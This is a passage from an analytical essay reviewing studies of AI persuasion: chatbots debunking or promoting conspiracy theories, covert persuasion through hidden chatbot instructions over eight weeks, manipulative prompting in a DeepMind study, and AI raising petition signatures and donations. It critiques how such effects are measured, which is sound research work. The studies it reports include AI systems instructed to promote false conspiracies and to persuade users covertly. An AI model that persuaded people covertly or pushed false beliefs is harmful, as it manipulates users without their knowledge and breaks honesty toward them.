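| Chatbot | Change in belief after debunking (points) | Change in belief after promotion (points) | Change in share willing to promote the theory publicly, after promotion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | +8.5 |

None of the increases in the last column was statistically significant, although two came close. Across all four chatbots, debunking reduced the share of participants willing to promote their theory publicly by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share willing to post against it by 22.2. The fourth chatbot, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

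The chatbots therefore readily changed private belief in both directions, but they changed public expression mostly when debunking. In conversations where the chatbot followed its instructions, debunking changed posts about three times as much as promotion did. The paper also gives a ratio of 28 for all conversations, but this largely reflects GPT-5.2's refusals. Someone who judged these chatbots only by what people would say in public would conclude that the debunkers were far more persuasive, which the private ratings don't support.

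Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about doubtful claims in public because sharing false content can damage their reputation. Such an audience effect could distort a comparison of delta rates. In support, they found the same imbalance among participants whose private belief had not moved towards the chatbot's side. Debunking seems to have made some of these people less willing to spread a theory they believed as much as before. However, the conversation determined who ended up in this group, so people unmoved by debunking may differ from people unmoved by promotion.

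The imbalance might also come from the size of individual changes. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while promotion moved only 7% that far, although the average changes were similar. The same tendency appeared in the fourth experiment. If people rewrite a post only after a large change of mind, debunking would affect posts more even if nobody worried about their reputation.

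Participants' starting positions may also have mattered. If few would have posted against their theory at the start, promotion could not have reduced that number much. This doesn't explain why promotion added so few posts in favour, unless most people who would ever write one were already willing to.

Demand effects might explain the difference. Costello and colleagues think they don't, because they assume that participants felt the same pressure to please when they rated their belief as when they wrote a post. That assumption is doubtful, because a participant might move a slider towards the chatbot's side and still expect university researchers to disapprove of a post claiming that the moon landing was fake. Moving the slider also takes less effort than writing a post.

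For good ethical reasons, participants did not publish their posts and only told the researchers, in a confidential survey, what they would say in public. The experiment therefore compares a private report of belief with a private forecast of public behaviour. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that such forecasts are informative about what people actually share. People might be even more cautious with real readers, or they might post more carelessly when no researcher has asked them to think about it.

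The results suggest that the admission rate could depend on which side an argument supports. A ChangeMyView poster might award a delta to someone who talked them out of a conspiracy theory but hesitate to award one for being talked into it. The difference may be smaller on the forum, though, because a delta is a smaller commitment than a post promoting the theory.

### What later surveys show

If people lower their ratings only because a chatbot has just argued with them, the effect should shrink after the conversation ends. Costello and colleagues (2024) asked participants from their first experiment to rate the same theory again after ten days and after two months. Among those who answered, the whole effect seemed to remain. The estimated change between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey was 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

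About 16% of participants did not return after ten days and about 32% did not return after two months, with almost equal losses in the persuaded and control groups. The persuaded participants who left had started with similar beliefs to those who stayed, but their later beliefs are unknown. When the researchers assumed that the missing participants had reverted to their original ratings, the effect was still 12.7 points. For this check they used a missing share of 14%, which is lower than either dropout rate in their methods section. If everyone missing at two months had reverted, an effect of 16.8 points would shrink to about 11, so dropout alone can't explain the result.

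Other effects have faded more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on political opinions remained after a month.

In a side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. The chatbot had hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to present both sides. In a survey taken while these instructions were active, the one-sided chatbot had moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, or 60% of the original. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for most of the following weeks, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant.

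The researchers assigned 4,423 people to the two versions. Of these, 2,922 answered the first survey and 2,504 answered the one three weeks later, with similar response rates for both versions. One belief faded more slowly than the others. Eight weeks after the first survey, people who had used the one-sided chatbot were still less likely to say that scientists agree social media is harmful. Perhaps people hold on to a claim about the evidence longer than a general impression. This might also help explain why the effects of the conspiracy conversations lasted so long, since those conversations gave people detailed rebuttals of their own reasons for believing the theory.

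If a change in ratings lasts, that rules out some kinds of misreporting. A participant who lowered a rating out of politeness to the chatbot has no reason to be polite to it two months later. A lasting change also wouldn't fit the temporary moderation that Cialdini's group found.

However, people can repeat an earlier answer without believing it. After two months, few will remember choosing 43 on a scale from 0 to 100, but many will remember saying they had become less sure, and those who want to look consistent can say so again. In the conspiracy study, participants rated the same statement each time for the same researchers, which makes repeating an earlier answer easier.

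Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the key question only in the final survey. According to Mummolo and Peterson, Druckman and Leeper did this in a study of political messages because they worried that participants would feel pressure to hold stable opinions. An AI study could have a random half of its participants skip the rating immediately after the conversation. If they showed the same effect two months later as the other half, repeated answers could not be the cause. It would also help to ask the later question in an apparently unrelated survey, because participants who wanted to please the original researchers might still want to please them later.

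Persistence also doesn't show why someone changed their mind. The experiments by Lundgren and Prislin suggest that views people adopt to get on with a partner can last, and people may persuade themselves while writing to a chatbot. Fading doesn't show that the first answer was false either, because people forget arguments and hear new ones. If an effect falls from 10 points to 4 in a month, politeness, a real change of mind, or both may have worn off.

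The 2026 experiments can't show how long belief lasts after a chatbot promotes a conspiracy theory. For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues told every participant in that condition that the AI might have used false information, then had a second chatbot correct the first one's claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. This result is encouraging about corrections, but it is also what one would expect if people tend to agree with whichever chatbot spoke last.

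### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can guess what the researchers want to hear. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues compared this ordinary kind of test with one in which users were not supposed to notice the persuasion.

The researchers recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built, which could search the web and help with everyday tasks like a commercial product. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for the next eight weeks. A control group of 1,106 kept using the unmodified chatbot. For another 1,422, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It was supposed to do this in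 a sentence or two where the topic fit naturally, at most once per conversation. The remaining 632 also kept using the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

Everyone in the final survey answered three questions about basic income, had a conversation, and answered the questions again. The conversation was about autumn for people outside the overt persuasion group. Velez and colleagues used the first answers to measure the effect of the covert campaign and the second answers to measure the effect of the overt conversation. About 81% of each group responded to the survey.

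Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. Covert persuasion moved support for paying adults $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the overt conversation moved it by 21 points. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no detectable effect of covert persuasion and no sign of one building up.

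Demand effects are one possible explanation for the tenfold gap. People in the overt condition could tell that their chatbot was trying to persuade them. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher on persuasive intent than the control group rated a chatbot that discussed autumn. For covert persuasion, the difference was only 0.13. The overt group also answered the same three questions immediately before and after the argument, which made it easy to report a change.

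But the two groups also differed greatly in how much persuasion they received. After five weeks, only about a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, only 60% of the covert group ever encountered the subject, compared with everyone who completed the overt conversation. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

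Adjusting for reach closes only about a tenth of the gap. Being in the covert group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation that argued the assigned side, so dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 on the people the arguments reached.

Covert conversations also contained less argument. The sentences that named basic income came to 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Covert remarks were also asides in discussions of something else, and people might have read them weeks before the survey. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, about two fifths of the overt effect. That comparison is less reliable because people's use of the chatbot determined who was in the group. Receiving more of these asides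 didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings received more than twice as many persuasive remarks as those with few, but their attitudes moved no further.

Exposure in this broader sense, including how much people read, how directly and how recently, probably accounts for much of the gap. The experiment can't separate exposure from reporting bias, because both changed together, but a rough calculation suggests that reporting bias is unlikely to be the main cause. If the overt conversation had a demand effect of 0.13 standard deviations, the average for the weaker messages in the economic tasks, the remaining effect would be 0.23, nearly seven times the covert effect. But a demand effect as strong as the one from asking for a favour could account for the whole gap.

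Before the field experiment, Velez and colleagues tested the two language models behind their chatbot on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. A single conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other, compared with the 0.36 they later found among registered voters. Regular study participants may be more eager to give researchers the result they want, but they may also read more carefully or have less settled views about basic income.

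To isolate reporting bias, researchers would have to give everyone the same overt conversation and vary only how they ask about it afterwards. Some participants could answer on the next page, as usual, and others in a survey that seemed to come from someone else. A later survey of the overt group could also have measured how much of the 0.36 effect lasted. Velez and colleagues had planned one for four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

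## Behavioural measures

Even a private rating is a self-report. A behavioural measure records an action with consequences beyond answering a question, such as giving money away. Awarding a delta is also an action, but its purpose is to report a change of mind, and the poster only has to write a few sentences. People should be less willing to fake a view when acting on it means giving up more than that.

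The acts that researchers have used run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding in this table.

| Act | Cost to the person | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to sign a petition anonymously | Almost nothing | The researchers |
| Clicking up to 100 times to raise money for a charity | A little time and boredom | The researchers |
| Giving up part of a study bonus | Usually a pound or two | The researchers |
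| Signing a real petition | A name, an email address and future emails | The organisation behind it, and the researchers |
| Changing the political forums one writes in | Time, over several months | Anyone who looks up the username |

Acts that require a greater sacrifice aren't always more visible to others. For example, a donation can be a greater sacrifice than a signature but more private. The acts also differ in whether they follow a request, as all of them do except a ChangeMyView poster joining a new forum.

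### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether AI can change behaviour. Its two preregistered experiments included 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Each experiment used eight real petitions on causes such as child poverty, nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs on farms.

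Participants first rated their support for a petition and for the organisation behind it. They then talked for about seven minutes with an AI model instructed to get their signature without revealing that aim. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition by opening its page, entering a full name and email address, agreeing to receive updates and pressing a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

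The persuasive conversations raised the petition signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also led people to donate 8p more of a bonus worth between 50p and £4. People who had raised money for the organisation were 11.3 percentage points more likely to keep it there rather than move it to another charity. The effect on clicking was much weaker. People made 2.3 extra clicks out of a possible 100, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

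These are large effects for a short conversation, but they don't come from the arguments alone. The persuasion group spent several minutes discussing the petition with a chatbot that urged them to sign, while the control group talked about something else. Some participants may have signed because the petition was fresh in their minds, or because they had just said they would. A second control group, whose chatbot described the petition neutrally and asked for a signature, would have shown how much the persuasion added.

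### Comparing effects on attitudes and signing

The conversations also increased support for the petitions, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the kinds of conversation that increased support most also won the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions, combining five AI models with three types of instructions. Across these conditions, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

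Each condition supplies only one data point for each correlation, however many people took part. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The results count against a very close relationship, at least in the first experiment, but not against a moderate one.

Random error in the measured effects also pulls a correlation towards zero. The researchers' test for differences in signing between the eight strategies gave a chi-squared value of 22.4 with 7 degrees of freedom. This implies that about 69% of the variance between the measured effects reflected real differences (1 − 7/22.4). A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as about 0.4 on average (0.5 × √0.69), even if the researchers had measured the effects on attitudes perfectly.

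The design could still detect a strong relationship. Conditions in which participants said they had learned more had larger effects on support for the petition, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and effects on signing were −0.15 and −0.16. But learning and support were both self-reported, so a conversation that left people feeling agreeable could have raised both.

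None of these correlations compares individuals, so within each condition, the people who came to support a petition may well have been the ones who signed it. But someone who picks the chatbot with the largest effect on attitudes can't assume that it will also collect the most signatures.

In the first experiment, instructions to provide facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts, but both raised signing by about the same amount. In the second, the factual strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at winning signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, but it had no advantage over methods such as helping people plan when and how to act, which raised signing by 21.2 points. A combined strategy that let the model choose among all the methods did best, at 23.7 points.

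### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and prompting action are different tasks, and that they succeed with different people. In their data, the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, and the effects on signing among those who did.

For the petition to end the suffering of mother pigs, facts about farming might move an opponent from 2 to 4 on the seven-point scale, but a person at 4 is neutral and has little reason to sign. A supporter who starts at 6 can rise by only one point. This person doesn't need more facts and may have failed to sign only because nobody had asked. If one chatbot shifts opponents' attitudes and another prompts supporters to act, the first will do better on attitudes and the second on signatures.

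The analysis was exploratory, and in the first experiment only people with ratings above 5 counted as supporters, so the "non-supporters" included people who were already mildly in favour. The researchers checked whether supporters' attitudes moved less only because their ratings were near the top of the scale, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern.

Petitions are an awkward test of the delta, which is supposed to record that an opponent was persuaded, because much of the increase in signing came from people who already agreed and would have had nothing to concede on the forum. To check deltas against petitions, researchers would need to look only at people who initially disagreed.

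### Why fewer people give money

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a test. This Google DeepMind study included 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side of a question, while a comparison group read cards that also favoured one side. In the public policy experiments, participants could then agree to sign an anonymous petition and give part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. Participants learned only afterwards that the researchers had invented the groups.

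The table combines results from two versions of the AI, one of which was told to use manipulative tactics. The two versions had similar results on these outcomes.

| Public policy outcome | One-sided cards | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Came round from the opposing side (of those who began there) | 31.5% | 47.6% |
| Agreed to sign a petition for the side argued | 33.6% | 39.5% |
| Gave up some of the bonus for that side | 12.1% | 14.6% |

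The differences in belief and signing were statistically significant, but the difference in donations was not. The relative increase was slightly larger for donations (21%) than for signatures (18%), but fewer people donated, so a given relative increase was harder to detect. The results therefore don't show that AI can increase signatures but not donations.

The increase in signing doesn't show that the AI made people more willing to act. Participants saw a petition that matched their final view, and the researchers counted only signatures for the side that the AI or the cards had argued for. If the AI persuaded more people and they signed at the usual rate, the count would rise even if nobody had become more willing to sign.

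In the finance experiments, the AI argued for either a safe or a risky investment fund. About 61% of participants who talked to it then staked a bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. But participants could bet on a mixture that went against the AI's advice, so the conversation may have made them more confident or more willing to gamble without changing which fund they preferred.

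### Donations to AI and to professional fundraisers

Fundraisers want donations regardless of what donors believe. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) worked with the UK AI Security Institute to compare AI with people who persuade for sport or for a living. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

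Three of the experiments measured attitudes. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved attitudes about 5 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Coaching the debaters against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

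The fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant talked for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group that talked about something else, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6p per person and the AI an extra 21.3p, just over three times as much. An earlier version of the paper gave the ratio as nearly three.

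The gap of 14.7p is more reliable than the ratio of the AI's effect to the canvassers' effect. The control group had only 341 people, so the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. If the gap stayed at 14.7p, the AI's effect would be about eleven times the canvassers' at the low end of that range and a little over twice theirs at the high end. Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from larger gifts, because it raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did.

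The setting also favoured the AI. The canvassers typed to strangers, without the voice or presence they would have on a doorstep, and couldn't paste in prepared text. Participants were paid to have the conversation and were giving away money they had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to larger or recurring donations, or to persuaders people already know and trust.

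In September 2026, about four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The original donations were real, but they don't seem to reflect a lasting increase in willingness to give to the charity.

The attitude changes in the other three experiments faded too. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Politeness can't easily explain the 1.9 points that lasted, though some of the other 11 may have come from insincere reports.

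### What posters did after awarding a delta

These laboratory acts took place within minutes of a conversation. Petruzzellis and colleagues instead followed ChangeMyView posters for a year. Among people who had posted on social or political subjects over a seven-year period from 2013, they compared 13,871 who had awarded a delta with 15,026 who had not. They recorded which of 51 political forums on Reddit each person had commented in during the year before the post and the year after it.

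Overall, posters who had awarded a delta were no more likely to join or leave these forums than those who hadn't. However, they were more likely to join or leave seven of the 51, even after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. For example, they were roughly 20% more likely to leave The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Several of the other six were for political jokes and memes.

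The forums these posters were more likely to leave were often the same ones they were more likely to join. If deltas mark changes of mind, posters should move away from left-wing forums after giving up a left-wing view, and away from right-wing forums after giving up a right-wing one. Because different posters change in different directions, joining and leaving could both increase. But posters who switch forums often and award deltas freely would produce the same pattern. The researchers did not check whether each person's move matched the argument they had conceded. The_Donald was the only forum with a clear change in one direction, and Reddit's restrictions on it and eventual ban might explain that.

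Forums whose language resembled propaganda and satire showed larger differences between the two groups of posters, with a correlation of 0.46 for leaving and 0.39 for joining. As in the petition experiments, these figures compare forums rather than people. The correlation of 0.46 means that such language accounts for about 21% of the variation between forums. It doesn't measure how much of an individual's behaviour deltas explain.

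A program could also use the text of a post to predict which forums its writer would join or leave, almost as well as it could from the writer's past activity. The researchers tested the program only on people who had awarded deltas, so this result doesn't show that the discussion mattered. Someone who posts about gun control is presumably likely to move between forums about guns whether or not anybody changes their mind.

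Posting on ChangeMyView seems to matter more than awarding a delta there in whether users change forums. The odds of changing forums were about 1.5 times as high for its posters as for similar users of AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum. People who invite disagreement may already be reconsidering their politics, whatever happens in the discussion.

The study gives only weak support for the delta as a signal of persuasion. The lack of an overall difference isn't strong evidence against it, though, since a poster who concedes only one point about taxation, for example, has no obvious forum to leave. A more sensitive test would specify in advance which forums each concession should make more or less attractive, then compare posters who had argued for the same view and received similar replies.

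### Behaviour has an audience too

A behavioural measure can make a false impression harder to create without removing the reason to create one. If people award deltas partly to look open-minded, they may also sign petitions to look public-spirited. People who signed the real petitions gave their names to a campaign group. People donated to Save the Children after a conversation with someone who had been asking them to, and the researchers recorded how much each person gave.

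An audience can also stop people from acting on what they believe. In *Why Are People Not Willing to Publicly Support Political Reform?*, Paler, Marshall and Atallah (2018) asked 2,496 people in Lebanon to sign a petition against dividing political power between religious groups. Of those randomly assigned to sign anonymously, 70% agreed, compared with 50% of those told that their names would be public. If everyone willing to sign publicly would also have signed anonymously, two in seven of those willing to sign anonymously would not do so publicly. Paler and colleagues attribute this mainly to fear of punishment by political leaders, neighbours and family. Among people on low incomes, the share who agreed to sign was 69% when signatures were anonymous and 44% when they were public.

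With a popular cause, an audience may have the opposite effect, because people like others to see them being generous. No single correction for visibility would therefore work for every petition. Researchers could apply the Lebanese design to AI persuasion by randomly varying both whether the AI argues for a petition and whether signatures are public. If the AI increased anonymous and public signing equally, a desire to look good in public would probably not explain its success, though participants might still sign to please the researchers.

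People can also act without changing their minds. In the second petition experiment, all eight strategies raised signing by at least 16 points, though some produced no significant change in support for the petition. Some strategies used people's wish to seem consistent. One of these, which raised signing by 20.6 points, led participants from shared values to stated intentions and then to an explicit pledge, so that refusing to sign would contradict what they had just said. Participants who already supported the petition could sign without changing their minds, and some of the others may have signed to keep their word.

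Requiring more money or effort to signal persuasion should discourage insincere people, but it also discourages sincere ones. Suppose a persuader changes the minds of 100 people out of 1,000. If half of those 100 say so, along with 2% of the others, there are 50 true reports and 18 false ones. If people must donate instead of report, and this deters 90% of the false reporters and 60% of the true ones, there are 20 true signs of persuasion and about 2 false ones. The genuine share rises from 74% to 92%, but the measure now misses 80 of the 100 people whose minds changed. Donations would also make a persuader look worse if the people it persuaded happened to have less money.

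Whether it matters why people acted depends on the claim. A charity choosing between a chatbot and a canvasser should count all donations, including those from people who gave because they felt awkward. Behaviour is also the right measure of whether AI could help someone run a scam or a campaign, because the harm or benefit comes from what people do. It should be measured over a suitable period, since a charity that relies on monthly donations learns little from a single gift of 21p.

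A signature or a donation is useful evidence that AI changes minds only if the person's beliefs were also measured before and afterwards. Many beliefs don't lead to any particular act. Liz Weeks could have changed her mind completely in January about cash as a Christmas present, and her behaviour would have given no sign of it until December.
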